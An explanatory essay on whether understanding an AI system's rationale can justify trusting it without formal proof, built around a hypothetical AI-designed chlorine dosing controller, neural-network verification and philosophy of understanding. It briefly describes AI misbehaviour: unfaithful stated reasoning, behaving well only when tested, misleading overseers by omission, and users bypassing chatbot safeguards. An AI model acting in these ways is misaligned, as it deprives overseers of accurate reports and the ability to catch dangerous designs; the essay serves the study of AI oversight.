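# Whether understanding an AI system's rationale can justify trusting it when formal verification is not possible

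## The question and the terms it uses

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deciding whether to rely on it or on something it has proposed. Ideally, the person deciding would have a computer-checked mathematical proof of safety, but usually no such proof exists. Often the person can instead get an explanation, which is a set of reasons, written by a human or the AI system itself, for believing that nothing will go wrong. Engineers, AI researchers and philosophers disagree about whether understanding such an explanation makes it reasonable to trust the system, partly because they use "understand" and "trust" to mean different things.

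### A controller for a water plant

A hypothetical water-treatment plant disinfects its water with chlorine. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, but too much harms the people who drink the water, so the plant limits the concentration to 4 milligrams per litre. The operator asks an AI system to design a dosing controller, a program that reads the plant's instruments and sets the chlorine pump. The AI system delivers the program and an explanation of why the concentration will never exceed the limit. The controller reads the flow of water from a meter and never lets the pump add more than 3.6 milligrams of chlorine for each litre the meter reports. The meter may read up to 5 per cent high, so the true concentration is at most 3.6 × 1.05 = 3.78 milligrams per litre, which is under 4. The plant's chief engineer must decide whether to connect the controller to the pump.

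The case is invented but plausible. Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) used large language models (AI systems trained on text) to turn plain-language requirements into control logic for process plants. They report in *Spec2Control* that their system generated 98.6 per cent of the correct connections on its own. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant that writes, explains and debugs control code. The engineer must start each tool action, because an uncontrolled command from a language model to hardware can cause physical damage.

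AI-written control programs work much better on some tasks than on others. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such programs in simulated plants that move and handle materials, though the tasks did not include dosing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 per cent of the easy cases and 24.51 per cent of the hard ones. Some programs that had passed earlier checks failed once the simulated plant began to respond, so the chief engineer has good reason to want more than a program that looks correct.

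### What there is to understand

The chief engineer might understand the argument that this controller is safe, the AI system's reasons for proposing it, or how the AI system works. People often confuse these three kinds of understanding, though each supports trust in something different.

The argument is about chlorine, a pump and a meter. If the engineer follows the arithmetic and has independent grounds for the premises, she can trust this controller in this plant, whether the argument came from an AI system, a colleague or a textbook. She learns nothing from it about the AI system's next proposal. The argument also covers only overdosing, so the controller may still underdose.

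Why the AI system chose 3.6 is a separate question. It may have derived the figure from the calculation, or it may have taken a figure common in the designs it was trained on and done the calculation afterwards. The argument is equally good either way, but the system's behaviour at other plants could differ. Where a meter can read 15 per cent high, a system that works from the calculation would lower the cap, while one that repeats a familiar figure would propose 3.6 again and let the concentration reach 4.14. Knowing the AI system's reasons therefore supports trust in its proposals for similar jobs. It is also relevant to what the explanation leaves out, since a design can serve a further aim that the safety argument doesn't mention.

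The workings are the computation inside the AI system that turns a request into a design. Somebody who understood them could predict how the system will behave on very different jobs, and could tell whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its design. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway computed the rough size of the answer, another computed the exact last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it is not how the model computed it. Researchers call a stated rationale faithful when it reports what actually produced the output, so the model's explanation was unfaithful.

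Anthropic also reported that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. An overseer in 2025 could hardly have asked for the computation behind a whole controller design. She does not need it if she can check every premise herself, since only the controller will touch the water. But if she has the 5 per cent figure only because the AI system reported it from the meter's data sheet, her trust in the controller depends on her trust in the AI system.

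### Safety arguments, formal proofs and trained networks

The chief engineer is the overseer, the person or group who must decide whether to rely on an AI system or on something it proposes. She has received a rationale, which is the reasons offered for a claim or an action, in a form a person can read. A safety argument is more exacting than a rationale. It is a structured case, based on evidence and assumptions, that a system will not cause a stated harm in a stated setting.

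Industry has long used documents of this sort, which engineers call safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and quotes a definition now common in AI research, which calls a safety case a "structured rationale" for believing that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm when used in a given setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". These are different properties, because an argument's comprehensibility depends on the reader but its validity does not, and an invalid argument can still be compelling.

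Formal verification means producing a machine-checkable proof that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a precisely written property, which is called the specification. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes techniques that model both the system and its requirements mathematically and then use an algorithm to decide whether the two are compatible. If $f$ is the function the system computes, $X$ the set of inputs it might receive and $\psi$ the property wanted of its output, the proof establishes that

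$$\forall x \in X,\ \psi(f(x)).$$

A test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in the specified region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The specification for the dosing program might be that the commanded dose is at most 3.6 milligrams per litre of reported flow at every meter reading the plant could produce. The engineer would welcome a proof of that, although it would concern a model of the program and not the water in the pipes. She should not expect a proof for the AI system that designed the program because, according to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), existing verifiers can handle only relatively small networks, far below the scale of modern general-purpose models.

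The AI system in the example is a trained neural network, a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, often billions. A training program sets these numbers. It repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs fall short of what the designers want, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the shortfall. The designers choose the network's layout, the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules by which the finished network turns a request into an answer. The numbers that training produces determine those rules. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei borrows a phrase from his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

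The programmer who wrote an ordinary program can point to the line that causes some behaviour and say why she put it there, but a neural network has no such line. A network may also lack an obvious specification. The *Verification of Neural Networks* lecture notes point out that correctness often has a natural meaning for a conventional program, such as that the program eventually stops, but that it can be unclear what correctness would mean for a network.

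### Trust, and what makes it reasonable

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added. Someone who relies on an alarm clock plans on its working and is disappointed if it fails, but she may feel betrayed if a friend fails her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses this contrast, which goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, to distinguish trust from mere reliance. A dosing controller probably cannot betray anyone, and work on AI often uses a less demanding notion of trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020), a person trusts an AI model when she believes that it will keep to a particular contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. In the water plant, the contract is to keep the chlorine under 4 milligrams per litre. Both accounts treat risk as essential to trust. The encyclopedia entry notes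 that a guarantee would remove the need for trust, so the question of what understanding can justify arises only where some risk remains.

Warrant is what makes a belief or an act of trust reasonable. In the encyclopedia's terms, trust is justified when it is rational on the evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. Trust can have either property without the other. If the meter's calibration certificate is a competent forgery, the engineer's trust in the controller may be fully justified and still end in an overdose. An overseer can aim only for justified trust, since she has only the evidence in front of her.

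Jacovi and colleagues use "warranted" in a narrower, causal sense: trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks expensive. The model may be excellent, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but the trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if someone made the model worse. One could test the chief engineer's trust in the same way, by showing her a second design with a cap of 4.5 instead of 3.6 and an equally fluent explanation. If she is as confident in the second design as in the first, her confidence came from the fluency of the explanation and not from the safety of the design.

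Institutions can create unwarranted confidence in the same way. Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic rubber-stamping. Unwarranted distrust is also harmful, because an engineer who refuses a sound controller leaves the plant with whatever it had before. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) therefore aims for calibrated trust, which avoids both errors. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that a user's ability to evaluate trust can at best improve how she uses an AI system, not the system itself.

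To understand a rationale is to grasp how its parts support its conclusion, which shows in what a person can do with it. Philosophers dispute what else understanding requires. If the engineer can work out that the margin disappears once the meter reads about 11 per cent high, she can tell how changing a premise affects the conclusion. If she asks whether the water already carries chlorine from an earlier stage of treatment, or whether the pump might deliver more than the controller commands, she has found assumptions that the explanation left out. Another reader could feel sure he understands the same explanation and be unable to do any of this. Understanding is illusory where a person's sense of understanding exceeds what they can explain or predict, and it may feel the same to them as real understanding.

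### Two starting positions

Some people hold that a safety claim cannot be credible without understanding. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) treats a poorly understood part of a system as a source of risk in itself, and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Seals in the shuttle's boosters had eroded on earlier flights in a way the design did not predict. Feynman argued that the safe return of those flights did not guarantee that the next would be safe while the erosion remained unexplained. Amodei applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that developers who do not understand a model's mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out, and that questioning the model is about as reliable as asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. However, Amodei wants developers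 to understand the model's workings, while the Ministry of Defence's "comprehensible" applies to the argument, so a person could accept either demand and reject the other.

Opponents reply that understanding is neither needed nor enough. According to the magazine Fortune (2025), some AI experts answer that people depend on one another every day without seeing into one another's heads. A patient can reasonably trust a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses. Even Wasil and colleagues accept that formal arguments too complicated for developers to understand could still be verified. On this view, understanding is not enough because an overseer can fully understand an argument and still be misled by a false premise in it. She may also lack any standard to judge it by. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree built for a task that takes expert knowledge. A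 layperson can follow every branch and still not know whether the tree decides in a sensible way.

### Why mathematics is the natural comparison

A mathematical proof is the clearest case in which following the reasons ought to settle a question. For example, an even number and an odd number always add up to an odd number. The even number can be written as $2a$ and the odd one as $2b + 1$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Their sum is $2a + 2b + 1 = 2(a + b) + 1$, which is odd. Anyone who follows this proof knows that 36 + 59 is odd without doing the addition, and knows the same about every other such pair, without needing to know who wrote the proof. Philosophers call a proof transferable when its steps alone convince a competent reader, and surveyable when a person can read and check all of it. This proof also shows why the claim is true, so it gives the reader both a guarantee and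 an explanation. If understanding a rationale can ever be sufficient ground for believing its conclusion, it should be sufficient here. Mathematicians have also argued about whether understanding is needed, because some proofs have been checked in full only by a computer.

The central step in the dosing argument is mathematical. Given the cap, the limit on the meter's error and the assumptions about the pump and the incoming water, the concentration cannot exceed 3.78 milligrams per litre. The chief engineer can check that deduction herself without trusting the AI system, but somebody has to test the meter to establish that it never reads more than 5 per cent high.

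## What formal verification can and cannot show about an AI system

A formal proof can replace the chief engineer's own deduction, even when that deduction is far too long for her to follow. But the proof shows only that a mathematical model meets a specification, and either may differ from what she cares about, even when the network is very small.

### A proof about two units

Suppose the AI system delivers a tiny neural network in place of an ordinary dosing program. The network reads $x$, the concentration of chlorine already in the incoming water, which at this plant lies between 0 and 3 milligrams per litre. It outputs $y$, the dose to add to each litre. In between are two units, each of which computes a sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

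$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x-2), \qquad y = 3.4 - h_1 + h_2.$$

Engineers call this kind of unit a ReLU (rectified linear unit). It is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise.

These equations are the model of the system. The specification is that $y \le 3.6$ for every $x$ from 0 to 3. The proof also needs a derivation, a chain of steps from the equations to the specification that a program can check. Trying out values of $x$ would never finish, because there are infinitely many. A quicker method is to bound each unit separately. Since $h_1$ is at least 0 and $h_2$ is at most 1, the dose is at most 3.4 − 0 + 1 = 4.4. That is true but too weak, because no input turns the second unit on while the first stays off. A verifier, which is a program that searches for a derivation, can do better by taking each combination of on and off in turn:

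| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $x$ from 0 to 1 | 3.4 |
| on | off | $x$ from 1 to 2 | $4.4 - x$, so at most 3.4 |
| on | on | $x$ from 2 to 3 | 2.4 |
| off | on | none | impossible |

The dose never exceeds 3.4, so the specification holds. Yet this controller would still overdose the town if the incoming water already carried 1 milligram per litre. The network would add 3.4, bringing the total to 4.4, which is above the plant's limit of 4. The specification limited the dose when it should have limited the total. Rechecking the derivation would not expose this mistake, because the derivation is correct.

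### How the cost grows

Two units gave four activation patterns, and each further unit doubles the number. A network with $n$ units therefore has up to $2^n$ patterns, and one with 300 units has up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Many patterns are impossible, like the one in the last row of the table, and a good verifier rules out large groups of them at once.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, was an early success. Their verifier extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems made of linear inequalities. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only when necessary, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that splitting is often unnecessary. Katz and colleagues tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks were about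 ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. This means that anyone who has an input that violates the specification can quickly show that it does, but no known method can quickly find such an input, or rule one out, for every network. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

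Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The 2026 problems still included ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The organisers also set 18 problems on the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the list of problems doesn't show whether any tool solved them.

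The properties are narrow too. A typical one is that a classifier gives the same label to a particular picture as long as each pixel changes by less than some small amount. A proof of this covers infinitely many pictures, but they are all nearly identical to the original. The verified networks are also far smaller than general-purpose AI models, since even a very small language model has a few billion parameters. This difference in size is the first objection that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

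The equations used in verification only approximate the running network. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only approximately. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly, but the organisers concede that the result in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

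In the competition, a tool that claims a specification fails must supply an input that the organisers can run. If it claims that a specification holds, the organisers accept the claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. Second place in 2026 went to a verifier that its developers built in two months by having an AI system write the code. An overseer who wanted more evidence than the verifier's competition record could ask for a derivation that a separate, simpler program can check.

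### What cheap proofs would leave undone

People who say that verifying an AI system is infeasible may mean that the computation would cost too much, that nobody has an adequate model of the world the system acts on, or that nobody can state the desired property precisely. AI systems that write proofs address the cost. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), OpenAI published ten mathematical results with machine-checked proofs in August 2026, at a reported computing cost of under $2,000 per problem.

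Some of the difficulty of verification will remain. One bad input is enough to show that a network violates its specification, but if the network meets the specification, there may be no proof short enough to write down. Understanding how the network works sometimes leads to a shorter proof. Making proofs easier would not have prevented the controller's overdoses, because the controller already had a complete proof.

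### Modelling the world

A model that covered the plant's pump, meter and incoming water would have been enough to catch the overdose. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using such models to verify AI systems in general. Their approach has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible. The verifier can also check the system's output instead of the system itself. In the water-plant example, it could check each controller the AI designs, even if the AI remained opaque.

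Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument for this approach is that testing cannot rule out a failure that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for understanding how structures fail, but weaker evidence for formal proof, since engineers achieved most of the improvement without machine-checked derivations.

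A proof of this kind is only as good as its world model, and small errors accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose a controller sets the dose once a minute and $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand. After 1,000 minutes, or less than 17 hours, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 37 per cent. The real probability may be much higher, but the proof would not show it.

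Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true. Hatfield-Dodds's point about the size of networks has less force here, since the verifier need not examine the network.

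Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares the proposal with what engineers have achieved. Software engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the program that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the code was free of certain faults, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

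Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Measuring the body's starting state precisely enough would also be difficult.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof can rely on that bound if it is true. She calls this sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows for everything that could happen and perhaps more. The chief engineer's 5 per cent limit on the meter's error is another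 example, because the engineer can use it without knowing the exact error.

Ammann's reply works well for meters and pumps but is much less convincing for a virus or a conversation, where a limit loose enough to be certainly true may be too loose to prove anything useful. The dispute over DNA synthesis machines, which build genetic material to order, depends on this difference. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, a modest aim that doesn't require simulating bodies. But they also suggest an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection has force mainly against this second suggestion.

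Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs, and switch to a simpler backup if measurements differ from the model's predictions. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring is one way to check this. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is therefore too quick to object that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

Dickson raises another objection that is harder to answer. Even with a flawless proof about a machine, a buyer would have to establish that her machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can hardly check this at all. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspection and so would still require trust in the people who run the system.

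Researchers have made more progress on writing and checking proofs than on modelling the world. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has funded projects on the approach, but in early 2025 there was still no compelling demonstration of it. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes one of its likely products, ordinary software that AI systems write and verify. He doubts it can replace trained networks at the tasks they do best, so people would still need a way to decide whether to trust those networks.

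### Writing "does not deceive" as a formula

An overseer might most want a proof that the AI system will not deceive her. A first attempt at the specification could be

$$\forall x\, \forall p:\ \text{asserts}(f(x), p) \rightarrow \text{believes}(f, p),$$

which means that whatever the input $x$, the system $f$ asserts a statement $p$ only if it believes $p$. The logic is simple, but a verifier could do nothing with the formula until somebody defined "asserts" and "believes" in terms of the numbers inside a network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They note that verifying a claim about an AI system's beliefs requires a reliable way to extract them, and that words such as "harm" have disputed borderline cases.

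Even with both definitions, the formula would permit deception. Suppose the AI system truthfully reports that the meter reads at most 5 per cent high, but leaves out that the pump delivers 20 per cent more than the controller commands. It has asserted only what it believes, but the chief engineer will still approve a dangerous design. Forbidding misleading omissions would require a formula for what a reader will infer from a message, which requires a model of the reader. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could specify that an AI system will not exploit human psychology.

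One could substitute something easier to measure, such as how often the system's statements match a reference book. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may track the real goal well until a system starts optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Sometimes it is better to specify the result instead of the system's honesty. The chief engineer can require that the chlorine stay under 4 milligrams per litre without defining deception. This works only where people can state and model the result they want, which they can't do for many of the jobs they give AI systems, such as offering advice.

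### The judgement that remains

Computer scientists argued about the limits of formal proof long before they applied it to neural networks. Kallel and El Louadi trace the argument to Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who wrote in 1979 that mathematicians come to rely on a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. Proofs of program correctness are long, mechanical and unreadable, so nobody puts them through this process. De Millo and his colleagues concluded that such proofs could not justify the same confidence.

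Small proof checkers overcome part of this objection. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check a proof, so people need to understand the checker but not the proof. Many people can read, question and reuse that code, which gives it the kind of scrutiny that De Millo and his colleagues thought program proofs would lack. A small checker doesn't bring that scrutiny to the specification, which is usually new each time.

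In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can establish that a formal object corresponds to a physical machine, because proofs relate formal objects only to one another and this correspondence is not a formal relation. Kallel and El Louadi extend the argument to meaning. If the chief engineer wants a mechanical check that her formula captures what she intended, the check needs a formal version of her intention, and she must then ask whether that version is faithful. According to Kallel and El Louadi, however many times she repeats this step, it always ends in "an unaided human judgement" that some formula means what a person had in mind.

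The argument is sound, but "unaided" is too strong. The chief engineer could write a second formula requiring the total concentration to stay under 4, and use a verifier to check whether the limit on the dose guarantees it. The check would fail, and the verifier might return $x = 1$ as a counterexample. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could similarly help by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. She would still have to decide which formula she meant, but she could use the example to decide.

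### How well people judge specifications

Advocates of formal methods often assume that people can read a specification and tell whether it is the right one. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) identifies 25 papers that claim this kind of readability for specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at which times. None of those papers tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

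Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran such a test with 62 adults, some recruited from a pool of public volunteers and others from formal methods research groups. The task was a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red opponents. Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. A case showed a starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans, presented as a raw formula, English text or a decision tree. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, at least one such plan would lose, or no plan could meet it. They also rated their confidence, and the researchers paid them more for more correct answers.

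On average, participants got 45 per cent of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give about 33 per cent, but calling every specification valid would give about 50 per cent, because half of the 60 were valid. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

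Participants who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves familiar with the field were highly confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Participants preferred the English text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, so the unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

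The expert group was small, the game was new to everyone, and the researchers caution against reading the results as a measure of how well engineers check real robots. In an earlier study that they reanalysed, people trained in a similar logic did better, but on an easier task, which was to decide whether a single sequence of events met a specification.

Still, this kind of mistake should worry an overseer, because she reads a specification mainly to find out whether it permits a disaster. The chief engineer could make the same mistake with the dose limit. If she imagines clean incoming water, the formula gives a safe result, and she may never look for a case in which it doesn't. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, and showing them examples of the behaviour a specification allows, but had not yet tested either idea.

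## What it takes to understand a rationale

Siu and colleagues' participants did not do significantly better with plain English than with formulas, so being able to read a text does not guarantee that a person sees what follows from it. Being able to repeat it does not guarantee this either. Suppose a shift engineer at the water plant has memorised the argument for the dosing controller. He can recite that the cap is 3.6 milligrams per litre, that the meter reads at most 5 per cent high, and that the concentration therefore stays at or below 3.78. But when the chief engineer questions him, he cannot say what would happen if a fault made the meter read 20 per cent high, or if the meter stuck at its last reading while the real flow fell by half.

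Both answers follow from one relationship. If $r$ is the reported flow divided by the true flow, the highest concentration the controller allows is

$$c = 3.6\,r.$$

If a meter reads 20 per cent high, $r$ is 1.2 and the concentration can reach 4.32 milligrams per litre, which is over the limit of 4. With the stuck meter, $r$ is 2 and the concentration can reach 7.2.

### What the shift engineer lacks

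Jonathan Kvanvig identifies understanding with grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). The shift engineer has the pieces and the word "therefore", but he doesn't seem to grasp the connection the word stands for. If he saw that 3.78 is 3.6 multiplied by 1.05, he would see that a larger error gives a larger result. But "grasping" is a metaphor, and Kvanvig's definition leaves open how anyone could tell whether a person has grasped a connection.

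Alison Hills (2016) is more specific. She describes someone who accepts, on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but who only dimly grasps how the second claim supports the first. This person lacks what Hills calls cognitive control, which includes the ability to draw further conclusions from the relationship between the two claims. The shift engineer clearly fails to meet this standard.

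Hills's account needs a limit on which questions count. If the chief engineer asked what would happen if somebody cut the meter's power cable, the answer would depend on whether the meter reads zero or freezes. The argument doesn't contain that fact, and she may not know it. But once she learns that the meter freezes, she can work out the rest, while the shift engineer still can't. A wrong answer counts against a person's understanding of a rationale only if they already had the other facts they needed.

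Strevens (2013) holds in *No Understanding without Explanation* that understanding why something happens is grasping a correct explanation of it. This requires grasping that each part of the explanation is true and that the parts fit together in the right way. He imagines a person who knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but who doesn't see how. Strevens says this person does not understand Kepler's laws. The shift engineer is in much the same position.

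Strevens rejects the stronger demand that a person be able to construct the explanation. Many people understand the tides but could never have derived them from the physics of gravity. This matters for overseers because an AI system may often produce a rationale that they could not have devised. Strevens left "grasping" undefined in 2013, but *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens 2024) proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. On this account, an engineer who grasps what "reads high" means could recognise a meter that reads high, for example by running water through it into a tank of known volume.

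An older view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, holds that understanding why something happens is knowing its cause. The shift engineer is a problem for this view because he apparently knows the cause, the cap. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, defends the view by arguing that the object of understanding is the actual causal relationship in the world, not a proposition about it. In later work he compares such relationships to a map whose variables can take different values, so that anyone who has grasped the map can anticipate how changing one variable will affect the others. The chief engineer knows the relationship $c = 3.6\,r$, while the shift engineer knows only its value at $r = 1.05$.

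Kareem Khalifa thinks this makes understanding sound more special than it is. He holds that understanding is simply knowing a correct explanation, and that the abilities involved are the ordinary ones scientists use to test explanations and discard bad ones. He could say that the shift engineer understands a little but lacks further knowledge, such as how much error the cap can tolerate, while Hills would say the engineer lacks an ability. An overseer doesn't need to settle which of them is right, because the evidence in either case would be how the person answers when the conditions change.

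Philosophers also disagree about how deep the knowledge must go. Bradford Skow argues that a person who knows that litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid can still fail to understand why it turned red, if she doesn't know how acid has that effect. Grimm replies that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding, since people who know no chemistry still understand why their eyes water when they chop onions. If Grimm is right, the chief engineer can understand the rationale for the controller without knowing what makes the meter read high.

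All of these accounts are mainly about understanding why something happens, whereas a rationale gives reasons to believe that it will. The dosing argument explains why the concentration stays low and also gives a reason to expect this, because the cap is what keeps it low. Some arguments may do only one of these. Galileo argued that heavier objects cannot fall faster than lighter ones by imagining a heavy object and a light one tied together with a rope. If heavier objects fell faster, the light one would slow the heavy one down, but the pair would also fall faster than either object alone because it is heavier. This contradiction is a reason to believe that weight makes no difference. The philosopher Peter Lipton thought the argument also lets the reader understand why. Strevens thinks it does so only if the physical intuition behind it is part of the correct explanation.

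A report of 10,000 safe test doses is a clearer example of a reason without an explanation. The chief engineer can understand the report completely and still not be able to tell from it what would happen with an untested kind of meter.

### Whether understanding has to be true

In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston. Historians of chemistry can understand phlogiston theory very well, but, as Strevens points out, the phlogiston theorists did not understand combustion. Understanding a theory only requires being able to use it to explain things, even if it is false, while understanding why something happens requires a correct explanation. In the same way, an engineer can understand a rationale whose premises are false, but she will not understand her plant by doing so.

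Catherine Elgin objects that even the second requirement is too strict, because scientists understand the world by means of models that are literally false. The ideal gas law is a standard example. It relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ by

$$PV = nRT,$$

where $n$ is the amount of gas and $R$ is a constant. The model behind the law assumes that gas molecules exert no long-range forces on one another, which is untrue of real gases. Yet physicists use it to understand why halving the volume of a gas roughly doubles its pressure.

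*True Enough* (Elgin, 2004) calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". They are useful because they exemplify features they share with the facts, much as a paint sample can show a customer a shade of yellow even if the match is slightly off. *Understanding and The Facts* (Elgin, 2007) concludes that an account of understanding should be sensitive to the facts without requiring literal truth.

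Elgin's critics reply that the understanding comes from something true. Strevens argues that scientists translate idealised models rather than take them literally. When a physicist sets the forces between molecules to zero, she is claiming that those forces make no difference to the approximate relationship between pressure and volume, and that claim is true. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* suggests reading Elgin this way too, with the falsehoods as a means to understanding rather than part of it. A review in *Mind*, *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin* (2020), argues that her view makes it impossible to say, in some simple cases, which of two people understands better.

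Strevens's reply is more useful to an overseer because it gives her something to check. A simplification is harmless if what it leaves out makes no difference to her question. Emily Sullivan discusses a simplification that failed this test in *SIDEs* (2024). In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The institute later dropped the assumption because it led to farms getting a disproportionate share of the blame. The assumption was no more false than the one about gas molecules, but it changed the answer about who was responsible.

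The dosing argument also includes the simplification that chlorine mixes evenly with the water at once. In reality, the water just past the pump must briefly contain more chlorine. This doesn't affect the townspeople if the water mixes thoroughly before it reaches them, but it would matter to anyone drinking from a tap beside the pump.

Explanations of AI systems simplify far more. Some researchers pair an opaque model, which makes the decisions, with a simpler model that explains them. Fleisher (2022), in *Idealization and Explainable AI*, argues that the simpler model can give people understanding as an idealised scientific model does. For example, it might show that the AI system lowers its dosing cap as the meter's error grows. It would leave out almost everything that happens inside the network, which would be fine if the cap depended only on the error. But if the system also raised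 the cap whenever a request mentioned complaints about germs, the explanation would omit a factor that affects the cap, and an overseer who relied on it would be wrong about those requests.

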